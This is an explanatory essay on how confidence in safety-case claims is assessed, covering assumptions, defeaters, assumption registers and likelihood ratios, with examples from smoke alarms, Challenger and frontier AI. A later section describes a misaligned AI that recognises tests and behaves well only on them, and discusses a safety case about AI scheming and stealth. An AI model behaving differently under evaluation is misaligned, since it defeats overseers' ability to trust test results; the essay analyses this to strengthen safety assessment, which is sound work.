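# Confidence in safety claims that rest on unverified assumptions: how expert and model judgements are elicited, combined and weighed

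## What a safety claim is, and what it means to be confident in one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and other systems whose failure could kill people, and AI developers and regulators are now considering them for the most capable AI models. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) quotes a definition that requires the system to be "adequately safe for a given application in a given environment". The application and environment matter because a system can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

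The argument concludes with a top claim, a statement that is either true or false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can establish a claim like that beyond all doubt, so whoever approves the system also needs some idea of how far to trust the claim. Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to the claim being true, and doubt is the remainder, so 90% confidence leaves 10% doubt.

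### A smoke alarm as a safety case

Suppose a landlord fits a smoke alarm in a family house and wants to argue that it is good enough. The top claim might be "if a fire starts at night, the alarm will wake everyone in the house". Two subclaims support it, that the alarm sounds when smoke reaches it and that the sound is loud in every bedroom. The landlord has evidence for the first from a test with real smoke, and for the second from a sound meter placed on each pillow.

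The argument from "loud in every bedroom" to "everyone wakes" also needs the premise that a sound that wakes adults wakes children too. The landlord has no evidence for this and has probably never thought about it. An assumption is a premise that an argument needs but gives no evidence for.

This assumption is false. *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* describes a 1999 experiment in which the researcher Dorothy Bruck set off alarms in people's homes between 1:00 and 4:30 in the morning, on two nights the sleepers did not know about in advance. Every adult woke both times, but 85% of the children slept through at least one alarm. In a later test of more than 600 children, 28% woke to the standard sound and 77% to a new one, according to FIA's *Research finds children do not respond to smoke alarm noise* (2019). The problem is fixable, since *Optimizing smoke alarm signals*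 describes an experiment in which an alarm using the mother's voice woke 96% of children.

The landlord would have been in good company. In a University of Dundee press release, the fire investigator Dave Coss points out that the law treated one alarm as right for everybody, and the packaging carried no warning about children. (Smoke alarms are still worth having. The London Fire Brigade (2013) answered news of an earlier, smaller study by stressing that they save lives.)

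Both of the landlord's tests were fine, but repeating them a hundred times would have made the landlord more confident without making the top claim true.

### Chance and ignorance

In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a demonstration he uses to separate two kinds of uncertainty. He holds up a coin and asks for the probability of heads, and people happily answer 50–50. Then he flips it, peeks, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate before repeating "50–50". The coin has landed, so no randomness remains, and their answer now expresses only their own uncertainty about the result.

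Aleatory uncertainty is about how a chance event will turn out, while epistemic uncertainty is about a fact that is already settled or that someone could find out. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the number of sensors that fail during a mission as an example of the first, and whether the evidence for some property of the system is really conclusive as an example of the second. In the smoke alarm case, whether the battery dies on the night of the fire is mostly chance, but anyone could have tested whether children sleep through the tone.

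Spiegelhalter sometimes does the demonstration with a two-headed coin. The audience's first answer seemed to be purely about chance, but it also depended on trusting him. Most calculated risks are similar, in that the arithmetic deals with chance but depends on premises about which there is epistemic uncertainty.

### A probability inside a claim, and confidence in the claim

Some safety claims contain a probability. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 10,000. Probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system, such as an emergency shutdown system, fails the next time it has to act. An engineer might be 90% confident in that claim, and this second probability is easy to confuse with the first.

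Barrett and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts that tomorrow will be sunny. Past records show that 1 in 20 of this forecaster's predictions of sun were wrong. If that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can say "sunny, and I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes the forecaster's method and record. It would make just as much sense attached to a forecast that already included a probability.

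In the shutdown example, 1 in 10,000 is the claimed failure rate of the equipment, and 90% is the engineer's confidence that the true rate is no worse than that, not how often the system works. In the engineer's judgement, there is therefore a 10% chance that the true rate is worse than claimed, and the claim puts no limit on how much worse.

A developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues contrast a strong claim, that a deployed AI system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker one that is easier to be confident in, that the probability of a given amount of harm is below some limit. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain did something similar for its main protection system. They judged the probability of failure to be ten times higher because of doubts about how the software had been developed.

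There is a mathematical reason for this caution. Bloomfield and colleagues model an assessor whose single most likely value for the probability of failure is 0.003. The assessor isn't sure, and so spreads the belief over a range of values using a log-normal curve, which is lopsided because the true figure can't be less than zero but could be many times higher than the best guess. When the spread is narrow, the average over all the values is 0.004. When it is wide enough that the assessor is only about 67% confident that the figure is below 0.01, the average rises to 0.01. This average is the probability the assessor should give to the system failing on its next demand, so greater uncertainty alone makes the system more than twice as risky to rely on, even though the best guess hasn't changed.

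### Why confidence is a judgement

Unlike the forecaster in the analogy, a safety case usually has no long record of similar cases behind it, since nobody has deployed the same new reactor or AI model a thousand times and counted how often the safety case was right. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat confidence as a subjective probability, a number for how strongly an assessor believes the claim given what the assessor knows. Measurements such as failure-free testing can inform that number but don't replace it.

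Two competent people can assign different probabilities after seeing the same evidence. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how President Obama asked advisers in 2011 for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%. The agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams assigned to argue the sceptical side gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%. Bin Laden was either there or not, so the uncertainty was epistemic, as with the covered coin. Obama complained afterwards that the estimates had "disguised uncertainty" instead of informing him.

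Friedman argues that rejecting such estimates as worthless would make most policy debate meaningless, because if nobody can judge the chances of an outcome, nobody can say that one plan is more likely to work than another. He is responding to critics, and quotes James Mattis, a former US defense secretary, who held that accurate prediction of the outcome of a military action is not scientifically possible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) makes a similar point about new technologies, where probabilities have to come from experts' qualitative judgements because there is no other source. When doing nothing is one of the options, people who decline to estimate are still making a choice.

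I find it hard to see a way around that argument, though it only shows that someone has to make the judgement.

 It doesn't show that the judgement will be any good.

Spiegelhalter's Scientific American essay gives two ways to judge whether one such number is better than another. The first is how well the numbers match what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Scoring rules measure this numerically, and a good scoring rule rewards people for stating what they really believe. The second is the quality of the assumptions behind the number. An answer of 50–50 is better supported if it comes from someone who examined the coin and watched it bounce on a hard floor than from someone who took a stranger's word for it. Most safety claims can't be quickly checked against outcomes, so confidence in them depends heavily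 on the quality of the assumptions.

### Vague words and unfounded numbers

The central difficulty is that a calculated risk is valid only if the assumptions behind it hold. The calculation can't show whether they do, so someone has to judge. In 2007, Bloomfield and colleagues called weaknesses in the argument, such as doubt about its assumptions, the greatest difficulty in the field, and they knew of no formal treatment of them. Two well-known American failures show how such judgements can go wrong as they are passed to the person making the decision.

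In early 1961, before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to evaluate the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. The Joint Chiefs wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later explained that he had meant "fair" as a warning, like a C grade. According to Friedman, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled reading it that way too, but the commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and Kennedy came to believe that the Joint Chiefs had endorsed it.

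Popular accounts often add that the Joint Chiefs had put the odds at 30%, and that someone replaced the number with "fair chance". The evidence for 30% is weaker than these accounts suggest. Friedman traces the number to what Gray told a historian fifteen years later, and *Vague verbiage in forecasting* repeats a version in which it was 25%. There is better evidence that the phrase is ambiguous. The same post describes a workshop poll in which people put "fair chance" anywhere from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

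A percentage would have made the wording clearer, but it would not have dealt with the premises. The Joint Chiefs had listed several that nobody had verified. They judged that the air strikes should succeed if they came as a surprise and the CIA was right about Cuba's air defences. Their assessment of the exiles as fighters relied on second- and third-hand reports, and they recommended sending officers to check the force and its supplies. They said ultimate success depended on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. The phrase "fair chance" stayed in the debate after most of these details had dropped out.

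The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' misleading figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

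The historical record was evidence against this. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a more reasonable failure rate for mature designs, that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA officials answered that for a vehicle with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

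The managers treated the rubber seals that failed, the O-rings, in much the same way. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. A test had shown that a seal failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. Feynman thought the erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening, so nobody could know that it would stop at a third next time. There was also a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and some at half.

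Bloomfield and Rushby use *Challenger* as a warning against unjustifiably precise risk estimates. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that NASA did too little risk analysis after giving it up during the Apollo programme because the results were alarming. The two readings are more compatible than they seem, because the risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 was very precise and did not come from any serious analysis.

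A serious analysis would have helped, but it would still have understated the risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, reassesses the shuttle's risk using everything NASA had learned by the end of the programme. It estimates that just before the *Challenger* flight the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found. Most of the gap came from dangers that the *Challenger* accident and the later loss of *Columbia* revealed. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold, but they had underestimated how much it mattered, largely because earlier flights had gone well.

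To judge a safety claim better, assessors first have to find and write down its assumptions, the specific reasons to doubt them (defeaters), and the conditions under which each step of the argument is sound (sideclaims). They then have to weigh the evidence, get probabilities from experts and perhaps from AI models, combine these into a level of confidence in the whole argument, and allow for the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Finally, they have to decide which assumption to check next, when confidence is high enough, and what to do about a claim that no available test can settle.

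## Finding the assumptions in a safety argument and writing them down

The landlord in the smoke alarm example never noticed the assumption about children, because the argument seemed complete without it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a way of building safety cases that makes such gaps easier to see. The writer has to make every step of the argument deductive, which means that if the step's premises are true, its conclusion must be true. If a step isn't deductive, the writer has to add the missing premise.

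Barrett and colleagues apply this to an AI system that might help people carry out new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test a system for attacks that nobody has invented, so the developer argues that it would react in time. It claims that it would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
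- The developer revises the safety case within five days.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

One, five and one make seven, but the conclusion doesn't follow yet. The developer could finish each task on time and still lose a week between them, for instance if the monitoring report sits in someone's inbox. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a sideclaim, a condition that the step needs in order to be sound: the developer does the three things one after another with no delay in between. If W is the sideclaim, S₁ to S₃ are the subclaims and C is the conclusion, the step now has the form

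(W and S₁ and S₂ and S₃) implies C.

Logically, the sideclaim W is another premise. Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate because it concerns whether the reasoning works, which reviewers should examine directly. For example, when a safety case goes through a system's hazards one by one, the sideclaim is that the list of hazards is complete. The writer can support a sideclaim with evidence or leave it as an explicit assumption.

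Anyone can make any argument deductive by adding the sideclaim "if the subclaims are true, so is the conclusion", but this is cheating because it gives a reviewer nothing to check. A useful sideclaim is about a specific condition that could turn out to be false.

A deductive argument can also fail because a word changes meaning, which Barrett and colleagues list as a separate thing to check. Their own example has a problem of this kind. Strictly speaking, the top claim becomes false as soon as the system makes the new attack possible, but the developer learns this only after revising the safety case. The days add up only if "becoming false" means "being found false". The revision also has to reach the right conclusion, because a developer that spends five days on it and wrongly decides that the system is still safe will leave the system running.

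Some philosophers think that this approach misrepresents ordinary argument, and its name, "natural language deductivism", began as an insult. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the name with pride. They accept that the premises are only plausible, so the conclusion is only plausible too. But they argue that if the premises merely "strongly suggest" the conclusion, either the step is a fallacy or a premise is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Making a step deductive therefore keeps all the uncertainty but moves it into a written premise that people can argue about.

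### What someone measured and what it means

Bloomfield and Rushby also split each use of evidence into a claim about "something measured" and a claim about "something useful". Their best example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put extra armour on its planes. It had counted the bullet holes in planes that came back from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage.

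The Air Force wanted to know which planes would survive, but it had measured damage only on the planes that came back. To infer survival from that damage, it would have had to assume that these planes were like the ones that didn't return. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that they were different, because planes hit in the engine had mostly failed to return. The armour therefore belonged on the parts where the returning planes had few holes.

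In the seven-day example, the evidence for the last subclaim is a successful test of the developer's emergency protocol. The measured claim is that staff took the system offline in time during the test. The useful claim is that they would do so in a real emergency, which depends on a sideclaim that the test conditions match real ones. Barrett and colleagues add a defeater, or specific reason for doubt, which is that the company may not follow its own protocol under pressure. Switching off a major product is expensive, and a drill doesn't impose that cost, so repeating the drill successfully would not remove the doubt.

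Another part of the same argument starts from the claim that no new kind of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of losses in the seven days after its detection. From this the developer concludes that an attack using AI wouldn't cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days either. The obvious assumption is that attacks using AI will resemble earlier ones. A less obvious one is that the two periods match. The historical week starts when someone detects the attack, while the developer's week includes the time before detection, so the historical figure leaves out some of the harm that matters. Barrett and colleagues point out another gap themselves, that this part of the argument considers only money. (They invented the details for illustration and don't present the argument as a strong one.)

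### Searching for defeaters

A defeater can target a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer cites a timed drill as evidence that it would shut its system down within a day. A reviewer might know that the company once refused to withdraw a dangerous product, which counts against the claim itself. Or the reviewer might find that someone recorded the drill's timings wrongly, which undermines the evidence. Or the timings might be right, but the staff knew it was a drill, which weakens the inference that they would act as quickly in a real emergency. Every important claim is worth testing in all three ways.

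Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, once someone attaches even a vague worry to a claim, such as "I think there is something wrong here", that claim counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on it, up to the top claim. Someone then has to dismiss the worry or sharpen it into a definite objection and investigate. If the objection is right, the developer must change the argument or the system, unless the risk is small enough to accept the objection as a residual doubt. The developer has to keep count of these doubts because small risks can add up, and ten might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

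Developers usually want their safety case to succeed, so they tend to find support for it. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest giving other people the job of finding flaws in the argument. They compare this to a court, where the defence lawyer doesn't have to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side. In their proposal, the team that wrote the case looks for flaws first, then experts elsewhere in the company, then outsiders such as government agencies or independent researchers. The team repairs the argument after each round.

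The team can also hold a pre-mortem, in which members imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. This makes doubts easier to raise, since nobody has to claim that the case *will* fail. Language models can suggest defeaters too. Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist of common mistakes. One is citing a test as evidence that an AI system lacks an ability when the test's designers had assumed that the system lacked it. Another is choosing an unusually hard test task, so that the system looks less capable than it is.

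The comparison with a court is a bit generous, because the developer pays the internal challengers and may limit what outsiders see. The evidence that outside review works is also mostly testimony. Barrett and colleagues cite a review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers' mindset, as they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. That explanation is plausible, but this is one case, and nobody knows what the reviewers missed.

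### Assumption-Based Planning

Military planners have a similar problem, and around the end of the Cold War researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for finding the assumptions in the US Army's long-range plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. They deliberately include well-supported assertions, because people in an organisation often mistake their judgements for facts. This is broader than the definition of an assumption as a premise without evidence, and it stops people from keeping a premise off the list by insisting that everyone knows it's true.

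An assumption is important if its proving false would require significant changes to the organisation's plans. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar renames the important assumptions "load-bearing" and illustrates the method with a plan for a romantic dinner. The assumption that the other person is free on Friday is load-bearing. It is very vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but much less so if it is for a spouse's birthday.

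Planners concentrate on assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable, and prepare signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for them. A signpost is a warning sign that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain when the table is outdoors. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as taking an unreliable car to the garage before the dinner. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, such as asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow their car.

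In the seven-day example, the assumption that the developer will follow its protocol is load-bearing, and it becomes more vulnerable as more customers depend on the system. One signpost might be managers arguing for an extension during a minor incident. The developer could shape the outcome by giving the decision to someone with no responsibility for sales, and hedge by arranging for the company that hosts the system to cut it off if the developer doesn't.

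The hardest part is finding assumptions that nobody has stated. Dewar and colleagues suggest asking what would have to be true of the world for each choice in a plan to be the right one. "We will stress offensive operations" is a good place to start because an army could sensibly choose otherwise, whereas no army would aim for the opposite of "We will produce the highest quality soldiers." Another clue is that a plan depends on something but includes no discussion of what to do if that thing fails.

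When they applied this to a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they and the people who had drafted it agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. They published some of these as examples, and in retrospect judged only the implicit ones among them to be arguably important. One of those was that American long-range weapons would work well enough to matter. The sample is small and they were judging their own work, but the result suggests that a safety case's official list of assumptions is a poor guide to which assumptions are dangerous.

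Dewar gets help from newcomers by showing them the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of". People enjoy adding something obvious that the experts left out, and he reports that some of the most critical assumptions are found this way.

### Rating how well founded an assumption is

A long list of assumptions is hard to use unless someone rates them. Risk analysts have several ways to do this. In one, based on what the risk researcher Terje Aven called assumption deviation risk, the analyst asks how far reality might depart from an assumption, how likely that is, what effect it would have, and how good the knowledge behind these answers is.

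In *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues turn this into a scoring procedure and apply it to the risk of flooding at a nuclear power plant. They compare the deviation that experts expect with the margin, which is how far the assumption could be wrong before the decision would change. The expected deviation is the experts' estimate minus the assumed value, divided by the assumed value. If the developer assumes that a shutdown takes one day and an expert expects three, the deviation is (3 − 1)/1, or 200%. In the seven-day example, the margin is zero because the three subclaims already use all seven days, so any delay makes the claim false. This is easy to miss when each deadline looks reasonable on its own.

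The analyst then scores the strength of the knowledge from 1 to 3 on five criteria: how realistic the assumptions are, how well people understand the phenomenon, how good the data are, how much peers agree, and how competent the experts are. The overall score is a weighted average of these. An assumption counts as very critical if the knowledge behind it is weak and a deviation from it could take the risk past the safety limit.

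NUSAP, an older scheme that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed for science used in policy, has a similar aim. Analysts give a number a "pedigree", a set of scores for things like the quality of the data behind it and the rigour of the method. A low score means the number is poorly founded, not that it is probably wrong. A guess that a shutdown takes a day would score low even if it were correct.

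These ratings help people compare assumptions, but the cut-offs are fairly arbitrary. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues put every likelihood of deviation above 30% in the same top band, so 31% counts the same as 95%. They also consider only assumptions that change a number in the risk model, the quantitative model of how a hazard leads to harm. Their method doesn't cover assumptions about the model's structure, such as the assumption that it includes every hazard.

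### Keeping a register

An assumption register is a list that a developer keeps up to date after finishing the safety case. For each assumption it records the evidence, how confident people are, who is responsible for watching it, and what would show that it no longer holds. Entries for the seven-day example might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Owner | What would invalidate it |
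|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company follows its shutdown protocol under pressure | One successful drill | Low | Chief executive | Managers delay a shutdown in a real incident |
| No time passes between detection, revision and shutdown | None | Low | Head of incident response | A report waits overnight for someone to read it |
| Attacks using AI cause losses no faster than earlier attacks did | Records of past losses | Low | Head of threat analysis | One attack spreads much faster than any before it |

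*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, argues for keeping track of the assumptions behind risk models for advanced AI. The usual way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but the catastrophes these models describe haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Tracking the assumptions is more manageable. The experts wanted a system that links each number in a risk model to the assumptions behind it, along with the evidence for each assumption and the level of confidence in it. The assumptions include how often attackers try a given method, how much skill each step takes, and how well defences work.

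Such assumptions can become outdated. Participants generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule was not enough. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a fresh set of test results could each be a reason to reassess them. Jackson and colleagues ask who would have access to the relevant information and the authority to act on it, though they don't propose a named owner for each assumption. Without someone who has both the information and the authority, the entry about the shutdown protocol could stay at "low" for years while the company kept citing the safety case.

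### Doubts that nobody thinks of

All these methods find only the doubts that occur to someone. Dewar and colleagues admit that planners can't know when they have found every important assumption, though repeating the exercise helps because each round starts with the list from the last. Some assumptions are especially hard to catch because they never appear in the argument. Flage and Askeland point out in *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* (2020) that an expert who gives a probability may be relying on an unwritten belief about how the system works.

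A search for assumptions can also fail because people dismiss what it finds. Dewar describes American officers who met in 1940 to imagine how a war might start. One suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed it out of hand. Recording the suggestion in a register, even marked "unlikely", would have been more useful.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the search to continue until the people responsible are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. That goal is sensible, but it requires judging doubts that nobody has raised, and a list of answered defeaters is weak evidence that it has been met. A short list could mean that the argument is strong or that the search was superficial. A review by new people is more informative. If outsiders quickly find serious problems that the company's own reviewers missed, there are probably more.

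Jackson and colleagues describe a similar problem with risk models. Because a risk model covers only some of the ways harm could happen, its result may be a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be good enough for comparing two safeguards, but not for establishing that a system is safe enough.

### Does answering a defeater raise confidence?

Suppose the developer investigates the worry about the shutdown protocol and shows that it is unfounded. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether confidence should now be higher than before anyone raised the worry, or only return to where it was. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the claim as if the defeater had never been there, but their rule is for deciding whether a claim counts as supported, not how probable it is.

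Ruling out a doubt should raise confidence above its original level only if that level already allowed for the doubt. One assessor might see a 20% chance that the company would ignore its protocol, and give the seven-day claim a 10% chance of being true if it would and a 90% chance if it wouldn't. Overall confidence is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 74%, and should rise to 90% if the developer rules the problem out completely. A second assessor who never considered the problem might start at 90%. This assessor should drop to 74% on hearing of it and return to 90% once the developer has ruled it out.

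Most assessors are probably somewhere in between, with a vague allowance for things they haven't thought of. When a worry is answered, they should raise their confidence a little at most, because the answer is rarely complete and often depends on new assumptions. But if the worry was justified and the developer fixed the system, for instance by giving an outside body the power to switch it off, confidence can end up higher than it started because the system is safer.

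When reviewers find a defeater, they also learn something about how carefully the developer built the argument. If they keep finding serious problems that the developer hadn't anticipated, confidence can reasonably fall even if the developer has answered every one.

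## How much a piece of evidence counts when its meaning rests on an assumption

An assumption register shows which premises are doubtful, but not how much a good test result still counts if one of them might be false. To work that out, an assessor has to distinguish how probable a claim is from how much the evidence has changed that probability.

Suppose an engineer is 98% sure that a program has no serious bugs, runs a test that any program would pass, and is still 98% sure afterwards. The final probability is high, but it owes nothing to the test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, therefore judge evidence with confirmation measures, which put a number on what it changes. Write P(C | E) for the probability of a claim C given the evidence E, and P(E | not C) for the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. Three of the measures are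 then:

- Keynes: log [P(C | E) / P(C)]
- Eells: P(C | E) − P(C)
- Good: log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

John Maynard Keynes divided the claim's probability after the evidence by its probability before, and Ellery Eells subtracted the earlier probability from the later one. I. J. Good compared how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. By all three measures, the engineer's test is no evidence for or against the claim. Good's measure has the practical advantage of making assessors imagine that they are wrong.

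The fraction inside Good's logarithm is the likelihood ratio, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1:1, and 75% is odds of 3:1. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. For example, suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 10, from 1:99 to 10:99, so someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill. People who try this puzzle guess 85% on average. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that these people may be reporting how strongly the result points to disease rather than how likely the disease is.

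### A test that might not be valid

Suppose a safe system passes a certain test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time. A pass favours safety by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, so an assessor who was 50% confident that the system is safe should become 95% confident.

Now suppose there is only a 70% chance that the test is valid, perhaps because nobody knows whether its conditions match real use. If it is invalid, every system passes it 95% of the time, safe or not. Then:

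P(pass | safe) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.95

P(pass | unsafe) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32

The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 3, so the assessor should end up about 75% confident that the system is safe. A 30% doubt about the test's validity removes most of its value as evidence, because an unsafe system is much more likely to pass an invalid test than a valid one. If an unsafe system does pass, it is about eight times as likely that the test was invalid as that the system passed a valid test by luck.

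Making the test stricter or repeating it barely raises the ratio. Even if no unsafe system could pass a valid version, an unsafe system would still have a 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 chance of passing because the test might be invalid, so the ratio would be 0.95/0.285, or about 3.3. If the test were certain to be valid, a second pass would raise the ratio from 19 to 361. With a 0.3 chance that it is invalid, a second pass raises the ratio only from 3.0 to 3.3, and further passes leave it at about 3.3. In general, if the chance that the test is valid is v, the ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − v).

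| Chance that the test is valid | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 99% | 100 | 99% |

This cap depends on two conditions. First, an invalid test must pass systems at least as readily as a valid test passes safe ones. An invalid test that gave random results would weaken the evidence less, because ten passes in a row would show that the results probably weren't random. Second, the test must be equally likely to be invalid whether or not the system is safe. If the test has a 60% chance of being invalid for an unsafe system, the cap falls to 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

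That second condition is a problem when the system can recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives a deliberately naive safety case in which a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, misbehaves on a random 1% of inputs. If the AI passes enough tests, about a thousand by my arithmetic, the odds that it is misaligned fall from 50:50 to less than 1 to 20,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI would recognise the tests and behave well on all of them. It then has at least a 10% chance of passing them all, so the odds can't fall below 1 to 10, however many tests it passes.

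Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change the odds. Kaur argues that if an AI adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits what all the tests can show together, and their separate ceilings can't be added together. Having too little data is a different limit. In Kaur's calculations, 520 prompts with no harmful answer favour a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 by only 1.3 to 1. A developer can strengthen that evidence by using more prompts, but doing so doesn't resolve a doubt about whether the prompts resemble real use.

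Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, though, and real attacks might look much more like the tests. Nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

### Which number to ask for

A developer who reports that a team of attackers failed to make a model misbehave usually doesn't indicate how often the same team would have succeeded against an unsafe model or a safe one. Both rates determine how strongly the failure supports safety. Kaur imagines a team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure by this team favours safety by 9 to 1. If the team instead succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, failures in five independent campaigns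 would together provide slightly less evidence than that.

Developers can estimate the first rate by running the same procedure on a model they know has the dangerous ability, like a positive control in medicine. But this adds the assumption that both models respond to the procedure in the same way. If the model under test recognises the procedure and the control doesn't, the control makes the procedure look better than it is.

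A test can also work perfectly and still provide little evidence of safety. Google DeepMind argued in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The evidence came from tests of stealth and of situational awareness, the model's understanding of its own circumstances. Poor results on these tests are evidence of safety only if a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm.

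*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges that premise with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update, with no stealth involved, crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. (The reviewers' other main example, a $460 million trading loss at Knight Capital in 2012, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.) The outage shows that ordinary oversight can miss a very damaging change, though an accident doesn't prove that a scheming AI could cause similar damage without stealth, and more stealth tests wouldn't settle whether it could.

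### When a second piece of evidence helps

The cap applies to evidence that shares a premise. Suppose the assessor finds a second test that is as good as the first and also has a 70% chance of being valid, but rests on an unrelated assumption. If the system passes both, the two ratios of about 3 multiply to nearly 9, and confidence rises from 50% to 90%. Repeating the first test could never raise confidence above 77%. Even a crude second test, with a ratio of only 2 after allowing for all doubts about it, would raise confidence to 86% when combined with the first.

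Bloomfield and Rushby arrive at the same advice using Keynes's measure. The most useful second piece of evidence is one that, given the first, would be unlikely if the claim were false but likely if it were true. Another pass on a similar test is less useful because it would be expected even if the claim were false.

Safety engineers call an argument with two separate lines of support a two-legged argument. One leg might be the results of thousands of tests of a program, and the other a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification, the document that defines what it should do. The safety case for Sizewell B's protection software used this kind of argument.

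Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculate how much the second leg adds. In their example, each leg gives 90% confidence if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they aren't. They cautiously count the claim as false if the assumptions fail, so one leg alone gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With two legs, the result depends on how likely both sets of assumptions are to fail together:

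| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

The second leg of the argument can't raise confidence above 90% here, because two sound legs are also assumed to be no better than one. With a testing leg and a proof leg whose assumptions fail independently, confidence rises to 98.1%.

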